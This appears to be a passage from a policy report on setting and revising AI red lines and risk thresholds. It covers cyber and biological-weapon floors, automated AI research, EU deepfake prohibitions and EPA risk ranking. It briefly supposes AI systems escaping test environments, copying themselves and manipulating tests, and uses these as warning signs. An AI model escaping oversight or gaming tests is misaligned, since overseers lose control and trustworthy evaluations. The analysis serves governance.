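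Koessler and colleagues list three judgements behind any such limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to consider the cost of safeguards, and how to deal with uncertainty about both. Regulators can also set different limits for different people. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them. A company that chose the 100-death figure itself would be deciding how much danger other people must accept in return for its product.

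### Why developers state capabilities instead

Most AI developers do not publish a tolerable number of deaths. Many set capability thresholds instead, mainly because capabilities are easier to test than risk. The evaluation organisation METR found such thresholds in nine of the 12 company safety policies it reviewed in 2025. Computing power is even easier to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it to identify models that need closer attention. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as an initial filter, because it is a poor guide to risk.

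Risk thresholds have other drawbacks. If a company may release a model only when its estimated risk is low, it has a reason to produce low estimates. It also has to decide openly how many deaths to tolerate, which few executives would want to do. On the other hand, Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that its latest model's risk is acceptable. A risk threshold also lets a company replace one safeguard with a better one, as long as the harm stays below the limit.

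A capability threshold is hard to justify without an estimate of harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds often ignore outside conditions, such as the number and skill of attackers, so they give little help in deciding how strong safeguards should be. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) also found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

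### An attempt at common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive minimum thresholds, or "floors", that would apply to every major developer. Companies could adopt stricter limits, and outsiders could check whether a model had crossed the common floor. A researcher at CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Global Call, supervised the project.

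| Risk | Proposed floor | Where the limit comes from | Main missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Completion of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | The point at which models first succeeded | Measured effects of safeguards; independent harm data for each type of attack |
| Biological weapons | None yet; the outline of a future rule uses a doubling of attackers' chance of success as an example | A signal from Anthropic's own trials | A validated test of the whole process; expert estimates of uplift at the hardest stages |
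| Automated AI research | Progress at five times the past rate for at least three months | The companies' existing thresholds | Evidence that AI caused the acceleration |

#### Cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues divide the world's cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to attacks on whole countries. For each type, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the loss per success, as in the pathogen example. They then estimate how much harm a model would add and adjust the result for who can use the model. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

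These are their central estimates for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

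Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a limit of $1 billion, taken from California's Senate Bill 53. The comparison is loose because the law's limit applies to a single incident, while their figures are yearly totals made up mostly of small crimes. To bring the yearly total below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open service gives them.

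Anterola and colleagues assumed the effect of vetting customers rather than measuring it, so the table doesn't establish that vetting is enough. Replacing the assumption would require data on how often criminals pass identity checks, take over customers' accounts, get round the model's safeguards or steal its weights. They also left out how AI helps defenders. Their conclusion about open services is more robust, because even if defenders prevented all the added harm from phishing and other mass-market crime, about $18 billion a year of added harm would remain.

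A model crosses the proposed floor if it completes the simulated attack in a test with a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten trials and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten, while the earlier models in the comparison never had. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having crossed its own cyber threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold at the time, so Mythos Preview's stronger result did not trigger a formal response under it.

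This floor doesn't follow from the harm estimate. In the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds about $49.9 billion in harm a year when any customer can use it, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes. A $1 billion limit would therefore have ruled out open access to weaker models too. Anterola and colleagues say their floor would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That makes the floor easier to defend, but it also means they didn't work out what level of capability corresponds to a tolerable amount of harm.

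The statistical rule is also flawed, because it lets one lucky run decide the result, which it was meant to prevent. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval chosen, a single success is always enough. Ten trials are also too few to clear a model, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. With 60 trials, that chance would fall to about 5%.

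#### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, but could not propose a working floor. There are almost no past attacks from which to calculate a baseline. The available tests mostly measure knowledge, while obtaining materials, stabilising an agent and spreading it also take physical resources and practical skill. Leading models already score about 52% on one virology test, compared with about 22% for experts, so a regulator would learn little from a limit based on that test alone.

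Anthropic has run trials closer to the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Testers judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. A better written protocol also doesn't necessarily make an attack more successful.

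The outlined rule would use a simulation to combine expert estimates for each stage. It would apply if at least a tenth of the simulated results had an uplift above a set level, such as 2 (a doubling). The regulator would therefore act before a doubling became the most likely result. But Anterola and colleagues don't derive the level from a tolerable number of deaths. In the pathogen example, a doubling would add 500 deaths a year, five times the allowance.

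They would count only uplift at the hardest practical stages, because they argue that better information barely changes the overall chance of success. Their own formula doesn't fully support this. When an attacker must pass every stage, doubling the chance of passing any one of them doubles the overall chance of success. Help at an early stage makes little difference only if most attackers would have passed that stage anyway.

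#### Automated AI research

No single path leads from automated AI research to harm, so Anterola and colleagues started from the companies' own limits. Anthropic's limit refers to two years of normal progress in one year, which is 12 months of extra progress. OpenAI's refers to five times the normal speed for "several months". If that means three months, the extra progress is also (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either limit. The proposed floor uses the five-times rate and measures progress with an index that combines many benchmarks.

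On Anthropic's version of this index, its models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. The same gain had earlier taken 357 days, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, and the model did not cross the floor. A company that kept up that pace for a year would make about 20 months of extra progress and exceed Anthropic's limit, but it would never reach the proposed floor. The two limits are equivalent only for a company that moves at exactly the stated speeds.

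### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union lets developers choose the limit, but those who sign its code must explain their choice. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which could pose "systemic" risks, roughly those with large-scale effects.

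Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each of these companies writes a safety framework that defines risk tiers, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and justifies the company's criteria for accepting risk. The framework also includes an estimate of when the company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The company has to say whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decision to proceed, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

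According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the risk tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and companies must define them in advance. Defining them early keeps a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it should go ahead only when all the systemic risks are acceptable. The tiers are therefore thresholds that a company can cross if its safeguards are good enough.

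The weak point is that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so two of them could follow the same procedure, find the same risk and reach opposite decisions. A company also has to consider its risks together, because several that each look tolerable can add up to more than the public would accept.

### Red lines that need no estimate of harm

All these methods assume that some amount of the harm is tolerable, which many people reject for certain acts. A ban on torture applies regardless of the number of victims, and a state can't defend a biological weapons programme by showing that it will probably kill nobody. On this view, some red lines for AI follow from human rights or existing treaties and don't depend on an estimate of harm.

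Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds tend to favour general welfare over individual liberties, and that people rarely state this ethical choice openly. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability tests are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights. For example, a test can measure how accurately a system recognises faces, but not whether the police will use it to follow peaceful protesters.

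A red line of this kind is also more stable. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons based on human responsibility would still apply no matter how reliable the software became, and it would not depend on a guess about the number of attempts, which changed the limit so much in the pathogen example.

Existing treaties and rights provide a basis for only some red lines. Weapons treaties don't specify how much microbiology a chatbot may explain, and no established right is clearly at stake when an AI system copies itself to another computer. The Beijing statement's red line on weapons relies partly on existing law and partly on an estimate. Its ban on violating the weapons conventions needs no estimate of harm, but someone has to estimate what counts as a "substantial" increase in people's ability to design weapons.

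A risk framework can still help define the scope of an absolute prohibition. Almost any explanation of how to grow bacteria gives a weapon maker some help, so a ban on all assistance would also forbid ordinary teaching. Legislators can instead use a risk model to identify the stages at which most attackers fail, and ban help with those stages.

Estimates also help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose a country bans software that infers workers' emotions, and past audits found violations at 15% of call centres and 1% of law firms. Twenty audits would find an average of three violations at call centres, but only 0.2 at law firms. The ban applies equally to both, but the inspectors should spend most of their time on call centres.

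Enforcing a red line also requires estimating probabilities, because no test can prove that a system will never cross it. Suppose the law forbids AI systems to claim to be human, and a system makes no such claim in 3,000 test conversations. Testers can be 95% confident that it would do so in less than 0.1% of similar conversations. If it has a million conversations a day, it could still break the law nearly 1,000 times a day. The regulator has to decide how much testing to require before allowing a system's release, and can demand more where a violation would do greater harm. Each violation remains illegal, even if the system passed the tests.

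### Researchers divided over a red line for AI research

Automated AI research is difficult for both approaches because no treaty clearly forbids it and nobody has a reliable model of the harm it might cause. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided over whether red lines were a good response.

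The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". This is weaker than a prohibition, so researchers who supported red lines in the interviews did not necessarily want to ban anything.

Those in favour could point to the scale of the danger. In 18 interviews, researchers described automated research as a risk that makes other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. A fixed limit is also simple and open. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

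Field and colleagues report the objections in more detail. One forecaster argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger that motivated it. The five-times rule illustrates this. Anyone with the data can apply it, but it would miss a company that moved at 2.7 times the normal speed for years. A company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

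The study can't show how common these views are, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random. One researcher identified the themes alone, and an AI system helped to classify the answers. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments specialists find persuasive.

Almost all the participants favoured greater transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and five clearly preferred this to rigid thresholds. But a red line on the speed of progress would need the same reports. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, where outsiders can't test them. Anterola and colleagues note that a company could also avoid crossing their floor by delaying a release, since the public record usually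 shows when a model was released, not when the company's own researchers began using it.

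## How could red lines be updated as evidence comes in?

In the pathogen example, a model was allowed to raise attackers' chance of success by a factor of at most 1.2, because the government tolerated 100 extra deaths a year. Suppose intelligence agencies then learn that attackers try 100 times a year, not 50. Expected deaths without the model double to 1,000 a year, so an allowance of 100 permits a factor of only 1.1. The limit would also fall to 1.1 if attackers still tried 50 times a year but parliament cut the allowance to 50 deaths. Better intelligence can justify the first change, but only a political decision can justify the second.

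An office that revises a red line should therefore record which of four things has changed.

| What changes | What bears on it | In the pathogen example |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate of risk | Incidents, intelligence, trials, forecasts | Attackers try 100 times a year instead of 50 |
| The test that detects a crossing | Comparisons of test results with what people later do with the system | Better prompts raise a model's measured factor from 1.1 to 1.3 |
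| The placing of the line | The estimate, the tolerated harm and the margin for error | The limit moves from 1.2 to 1.1 |
| The value judgement | Votes, court rulings, public debate | Parliament tolerates 50 extra deaths instead of 100 |

Without such a record, an office can relax a line and not admit it. For example, if a developer complains that a test is too strict and the office adopts an easier one, more models will pass even though nobody has argued that more deaths are acceptable.

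### Updating an estimate

In an invented example, an office counts serious incidents involving one kind of AI system. It estimates that they happen 0.2 times a year on average, or once every five years, and it will review its red line if the estimate rises above 0.3.

The office is unsure of the 0.2, so it describes its belief with a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible frequency is. Two numbers determine the curve's form: the shape, which works like a count of incidents, and the rate, which works like a count of years. A shape of 1 and a rate of 5 give the office's opinion the same weight as a record of one incident in five years, with a mean of 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 incidents per year. To update the curve, the office adds 1 to the shape for each new incident and 1 to the rate for each new year. This is correct if incidents occur independently and their true frequency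 stays constant.

| Stage | Shape | Rate | Mean per year | Chance that the true frequency is above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 22% |
| After one year with two incidents | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 73% |
| After five more years with none | 3 | 11 | 0.27 | 36% |

Two incidents in a year raise the estimate to 0.5, not to 2, because the office gives its starting estimate as much weight as five years of records. If it had started with a shape of 10 and a rate of 50, the mean would still have been 0.2, but the same two incidents would have raised it only to 12 ÷ 51 ≈ 0.24, and there would have been no review. The office should therefore publish the weight of its starting estimate before any incident occurs, so that it can't later choose a weight that gives the answer it wants.

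The review limit is also easy to cross by chance. One incident in the first year would have raised the estimate to 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33. If the true frequency is 0.2 incidents a year, about 18% of years will have at least one incident, so an office watching 20 such lines could expect three or four false alarms in the first year. Crossing the limit should therefore open a review rather than change the line automatically.

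### Should the office relax the line after five quiet years?

The estimate of 0.27 is back below the review limit, but that is a weak reason to relax the line, because there is still a 36% chance that the true frequency is above 0.3. To be 90% sure that it is below 0.3, the office would need 12 quiet years in a row, not five.

Years with few or no incidents may also be a result of the red line. If the ban kept dangerous systems off the market, lifting it would remove the reason for the good record. To find out whether it did, a regulator would need other evidence, such as figures from a country without the ban.

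Missing reports could also change the answer. If the office hears of only half of all incidents, each year of records counts as half a year of full observation. The estimate after the two reported incidents is then 3 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 0.55, and five years without a reported incident lower it only to 3 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.38, still above the limit. The calculation also assumes that incidents occur at a constant frequency, but the AI systems in use at the end of the period would have little in common with those at the start.

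The office has good grounds for relaxing a red line when it can explain why no incidents have occurred. For example, engineers may have fixed the weakness that made the system dangerous, so that it would be safe even without the ban.

### Incident reports, tests and forecasts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses AI to collect reports of harm and near-harm, mostly from the news. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reported incidents into the MIT taxonomy's categories, so an office can compare what has happened with what researchers have warned about.

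For its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission examined all 3,791 incidents that the OECD monitor listed from January 2024 to May 2025, about 220 a month. It found that the entries were often too brief to classify, that not all of them had been verified, and that many concerned events outside Europe. It therefore described its results with phrases such as "substantial part" instead of exact proportions.

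A count of news reports is also a poor measure of frequency, because journalists write more about a subject after a scandal and some victims never speak to a journalist. Incident counts also need to be compared with how much a system is used. If incidents double while use triples, total harm has grown but the risk per use has fallen by a third. A ban meant to limit total harm might then need tightening, even though each use has become safer.

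Tests of AI systems provide evidence before anyone is hurt. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts can update a risk estimate with results from benchmarks and from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But a test before release can miss harms that build up through long use. Participants in the Athens session on red lines therefore wanted laws that require developers to monitor the performance of widely used systems, with automatic channels for reporting incidents and periodic checks by outsiders.

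Forecasts extend further into the future and are useful for deciding when to hold a review. If forecasters expect a dangerous capability within a year, the office should not wait three years to review the line. But forecasts are a weak basis for postponing a review, because the superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

### Harms that must never happen once

The Future Society argues that incidents can refine red lines and show where new ones are needed, because nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose system might do. A harmful event also makes it harder to dismiss a risk as hypothetical, and a near miss can show that a system is approaching an existing line.

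Updating from incident records works for fraud or abusive images, but not for a catastrophe that must never happen, because there would be no incidents to count. Suppose an office expects one such event in 100 years and gives that estimate as much weight as 100 years of records containing one event. Ten years without an event would lower the estimate only to one in 110 years. A single event would roughly double it, to about one in 50 years, but only after the harm was done.

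Near misses are more frequent and so more informative. Suppose AI systems escape from their test environments ten times a year, and one escape in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. The expected frequency of catastrophes is again one in 100 years. If escapes rise to 30 a year, the estimate triples, and the office can act before any catastrophe has occurred. But the figure of one in 1,000 is a guess, because no escape has yet caused a catastrophe, so near misses are better evidence that a risk is growing than of how large it is.

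### How the EU added two prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices, most of which concern manipulation, exploitation, surveillance and social control. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list needs amending. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can amend it, by passing a law.

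EU lawmakers updated the AI Act's red lines in 2026 in response to the misuse of a chatbot, rather than because of the annual review. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot, Grok. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. The non-profit AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission called the images clearly illegal, but in March it confirmed that no EU law, including the AI Act, banned the systems that could produce them.

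A suitable bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was already under negotiation. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. In mid-January, Parliament announced that it would push for a ban on "nudifier" apps (Eunews, 2026), and Spain proposed one in the Council. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records governments' responses in February. Ireland supported the ban but wanted careful drafting. Belgium supported the aim as long as it didn't delay the package, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland objected that new prohibitions would slow the bill and make the rules less predictable.

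The Council added the ban on 10 March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill without it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*). Parliament adopted its own version by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). Members were voting on the whole package, so the abstentions don't measure opposition to the ban. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

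### Did a ranking of risks play any part?

There is no sign that a comparison of risks led to the amendment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies prohibiting AI systems that make sexual deepfakes by citing their spread and the gravity of the abuse, and does not compare them with other candidates for prohibition. A ranking by catastrophic potential would probably have favoured a different prohibition, since sexual deepfakes are not among the five most severe risks in the Delphi survey. Legislators acted on a large-scale violation of rights that hardly anybody defended.

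The Commission's first annual review came out on 20 May 2026, 13 days after the deal. According to The Next Web, it had been due in August 2025. The Commission used two conditions for a new prohibition. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without already being on the list, and other EU laws must leave a gap. Neither condition requires estimating probability or comparing severity.

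European Commission staff sorted the 3,791 incidents by legal category. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or came under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of those, or about 760 incidents, concerned practices that the Act prohibited or might need to prohibit. From these the Commission singled out sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted scams. It judged that the existing bans on manipulation might cover some scams but did not cover the deepfakes, because the systems that make them don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

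The incident records ended seven months before the Grok scandal, so a systematic review could have found this gap in time. If the Commission had published one by August 2025, legislators would have had about four months' warning. But the actual review is not entirely independent evidence, because it was finished after the scandal, which may have increased its focus on deepfakes.

The consultations provided less evidence of the gap. Most member states present at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, partly because the prohibitions had applied for only three months. The Commission also received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others. Just over 10% proposed new prohibitions, but the Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the list.

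The Commission's treatment of emotion recognition shows how a demand for evidence can favour the existing rules. Several respondents wanted to ban these systems in migration control, where the AI Act permits them as high-risk systems. The Commission declined for now, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Nobody could have had that evidence, because the rules had not yet begun to apply. The Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027.

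### What the new prohibitions cover

The bans cover realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell or release a system intended to make either. They also may not release a general system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material unless they have taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Users may not use any AI system to make such material. Police investigations and safety testing of systems for child sexual abuse material are exempt where national law allows them.

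The regulation lets companies develop the technical ability to generate images, so it does not ban a capability. For a general image generator, it works more like a threshold, because the product is legal if its safeguards are good enough. Those safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. As safeguards improve, companies will therefore have to do more, and regulators can raise the standard without another vote in Parliament or a change in the underlying value judgement.

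EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are severe but criticises the ban's drafting. The groups fear that a broad idea of "intimate" material will lead companies to remove lawful sexual content and health information, and that developers of general systems could be liable when other people break their safeguards. The ban partly addresses these concerns by excluding unrealistic images and consenting adults. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "reasonable" measures.

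The groups also object that the EU bypassed the annual review and its consultation of the people affected. This is a fair criticism of how the change was prepared, but the review was already nine months late, and even a prompt one would have required a separate bill. They also complain more broadly that politicians noticed this harm because it attracted attention, while leaving other gaps open. For example, European companies can still export AI systems that they are banned from selling in the EU.

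### Rules for revising a line

Fixed review dates require officials to examine a red line even in a year without a scandal. Besides the annual assessment, the AI Act requires a wider evaluation by August 2028 and every four years after that. But officials can miss a review date, as the EU's experience shows.

A trigger starts a review or a temporary restriction when a measurement passes a set level. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the research that AI systems do on their own or increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could improve, specified kinds of development would slow down or pause before any system had the dangerous capability. Wagman, who has worked on international rules against money laundering,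 argues that this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. However, each country would need to detect cheating by the other. A developer could also keep a measurement just below the trigger level, so regulators would still need regular reviews to notice what the triggers missed.

Many reviewers would want tightening a red line to be easier than loosening it. In the incident example, the office could open a review when its estimate passed 0.3 but relax the line only when it was 90% sure that the true frequency was below that. The AI Act has a rule of this kind for its list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can amend by itself. To add a use within the areas already listed, the Commission must show that the use is at least as risky as those on the list. To remove one, it must show both that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall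 level of protection.

This imbalance is sensible when a mistaken ban only costs money and a mistaken permission could kill people, but it is harder to defend when either mistake could kill people. A ban on AI assistance with virology might prevent an attack, but it could also delay a vaccine. An office that requires 12 years without an incident before reconsidering the ban would have to weigh the deaths of patients during that wait against the attacks the ban might prevent.

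Publishing the reasons for a red line lets outsiders find errors in them. For example, critics can challenge the Commission's argument about emotion recognition because the Commission published it. Independent approval helps prevent the people in charge of a line from relaxing it for convenience. Under one proposal from Athens, governments would set the acceptable level of risk and licensed outside bodies would check whether a model met it. Developers who failed could lose their permission to operate. Participants also suggested that developers make tamper-proof records of a system's abilities and limits before release, so that nobody could rewrite them after a violation.

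### Learning against commitment

Every rule for revising a red line gives people a reason to press for a revision. Suppose a company could earn $10 billion if legislators lifted a ban, and lobbying them would cost $1 billion. If the lobbying has a 30% chance of success, its expected return is $3 billion and the company should fund it. At a 5% chance, the expected return is $500 million, and the company would do better to spend the money on a product that complies. A firm commitment to a red line makes lobbying less likely to succeed, so it can change behaviour even if nobody ever breaks the line.

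The Omnibus gives this argument some support. It added two prohibitions but also postponed the high-risk rules before they had taken effect, and EDRi warns that companies have learned to reopen obligations they dislike. The groups also point out that systems already on the market before the new deadline may escape the full rules unless their makers substantially change them, so the delay gives companies a reason to release products early.

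A red line that can't be revised in response to evidence will sometimes stay wrong for years. The original list of prohibitions did not cover sexual deepfake generators, and a legislature that had promised never to reopen the list would have left victims without the protection of a ban.

Separating the four parts of a red line reduces the conflict. An office can let scientists revise estimates and improve tests at any time but require a public vote to change the value judgement. The principle that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons does not depend on an estimate, but it may still need a better test. Several Athens participants worried that an officer could approve a machine's recommendation without thinking about it, and no inspector could easily tell. A stricter test of human control would strengthen the commitment without changing what it forbids.

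Some red lines can't be cleanly separated into an estimate and a value judgement. Reinterpreting the word "substantial" in the Beijing red line on weapons, for example, changes both. Legislators could reduce this problem by recording what they mean by such a word when they adopt the rule.

### Who would keep the framework?

Updating red lines requires someone to collect incidents, repeat tests and publish revisions. Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress depends partly on institutions that can maintain risk models over time, independent evaluation, and disclosure that gives different readers different levels of detail. Some readers should get less detail because a full account of how an attack might succeed would also help attackers.

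| Body | Mandate or role | Relevant output | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarise research on AI's risks and benefits for governments | An annual report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance | It may not prescribe policy |
| OECD | Develop shared terms and comparable data | The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Its AI standards are not binding |
| National AI institutes | Test advanced models and develop ways to measure them | Evaluations and testing methods | They depend on governments and on access to models |
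| The EU's AI Office | Develop a method for reviewing the AI Act's lists | The Commission's review of May 2026 | Its authority covers only the EU |

The UN General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel in August 2025. Its broad membership could make its findings acceptable to countries that distrust Western institutions, but its annual summary of research is too slow for an incident that needs a response within weeks.

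The Athens participants saw a more technical role for the AI institutes, such as defining measurable thresholds for systems that modify themselves. The institutes already have an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Participants thought the OECD was better suited to developing common categories, so that two countries reporting a "loss of control" would mean the same thing. They also suggested that UNCITRAL, the UN body for trade law, could draft model laws for countries to adapt.

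Of the four bodies in the table, only the AI Office has a legal duty tied to an existing list of prohibitions. The Commission plans to gather evidence from national regulators for its next review, due in 2026, and to watch the areas it has flagged, including scams and emotion recognition. Enforcement of the prohibitions began only in August 2026, so the Commission will have little more experience to draw on than it had for the first review.

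Splitting responsibility for red lines among several bodies would be less convenient than giving it to one, but safer, because a single body would be an easier target for political pressure. The institutes could run the tests, the OECD could maintain the incident data, the UN panel could assess the evidence, and legislatures could decide what to forbid. One office would still need to combine the results by a deadline, because all four could do their parts without anyone noticing that a red line had become obsolete.

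## What do other fields show about ranking risks and revising limits?

People in other fields were ranking unlike risks and revising limits long before anyone proposed red lines for AI, and four of their efforts are documented in detail. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked the problems it dealt with. The UN's climate panel sorts the harms of global warming into five groups and reassesses each group every few years. Earth scientists have set limits for the planet as a whole. The states that outlawed chemical weapons have changed the list of chemicals they control.

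### How the EPA ranked 31 problems

*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987), written by the head of the agency's policy analysis office, describes the agency's difficulty in setting priorities. Nine major laws set its goals and deadlines. Meeting them all would have exceeded the budget, and the laws gave no guidance on which goals to drop. In 1986 the head of the agency asked about 75 managers and experts to compare the environmental problems, and they published the results in EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987).

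The staff divided the field into 31 problems that roughly matched existing programmes, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned waste sites. Over about nine months, four groups each ranked the problems by one kind of harm: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as corroded buildings and hazy air. They never combined the four rankings. Morgenstern explains that the agency had no common unit for comparing, say, fish kills with birth defects.

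The results supported that decision. No problem ranked high for all four kinds of harm or low for all four. Global warming, for example, ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for both kinds of health risk, so its place in a single list would have depended almost entirely on how the four harms were weighted.

The staff relied on judgement more than they had expected when ranking the risks. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. The 30 could have been a small sample of a much larger danger, or the worst of the group if the agency had studied the worst ones first. The staff also had trouble with overlaps, since waste that leaks into a drinking-water source is both a waste problem and a water problem. They finished the project confident in their rankings, but nobody tested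 whether a different 75 people would have produced the same ones.

They then compared the rankings with the agency's work and with opinion polls:

| Problem | Risk, as the staff judged it | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
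| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

The agency's effort followed public opinion more closely than it followed the experts' rankings. The agency may still have been spending its money well, because the staff ranked only the risk that remained after existing controls. Suppose untreated sewage would cause 100 units of harm a year and treatment cuts this to 5. Sewage would then rank low, but closing the treatment plants would bring back the other 95 units. Morgenstern accepts this explanation for water pollution but not for waste sites, where the risk seemed low even without large past spending.

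He suspected that moving money to the neglected problems would do more good, because the first measures against a problem are usually the cheapest and most effective. But the staff had not studied what any measure would cost or achieve. Leaving this out made the project manageable and less threatening to the participants, since the results did not directly imply that anyone's programme should shrink.

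### Why little money moved

In 1989 a new head of the agency asked its Science Advisory Board, a body of outside experts, to review the study. The board's first recommendation, in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), was that the agency direct its efforts to where it could reduce risk the most. The board was also asked to merge the cancer ranking with the ranking of other health risks, as far as possible. But according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, it declined to rank health risks at all. The board also objected to the study's list of problems, which mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of exposed people.

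The law was the larger obstacle. GAO counted about a dozen environmental statutes, each with its own standards, most of which assigned the agency particular tasks regardless of how the risks compared. Officials could shift at most $1 million between parts of a programme budget without formal approval from Congress. The agency's own staff had ranked the risk from abandoned waste sites as medium or low, yet the agency expected the national cost of cleaning them up to rise from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion in 2000.

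The auditors recommended educating the public about relative risks, but the public's ranking may not have been entirely mistaken. The EPA staff had deliberately ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared. A family living beside a company's abandoned chemicals, for example, has a complaint about fairness that a count of cancer cases doesn't include.

The study did have some effect. For its 1991 budget, EPA analysed how much risk each proposed change would add or remove. During the 1990s it spent about $1 million a year helping states, cities and tribes make their own comparisons, and Delaware used one to set joint priorities with the federal government. But in October 2000 EPA told a congressional committee that it would probably never use such comparisons to set priorities mechanically, because it also had to consider legal deadlines, costs, fairness and local communities'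 concerns.

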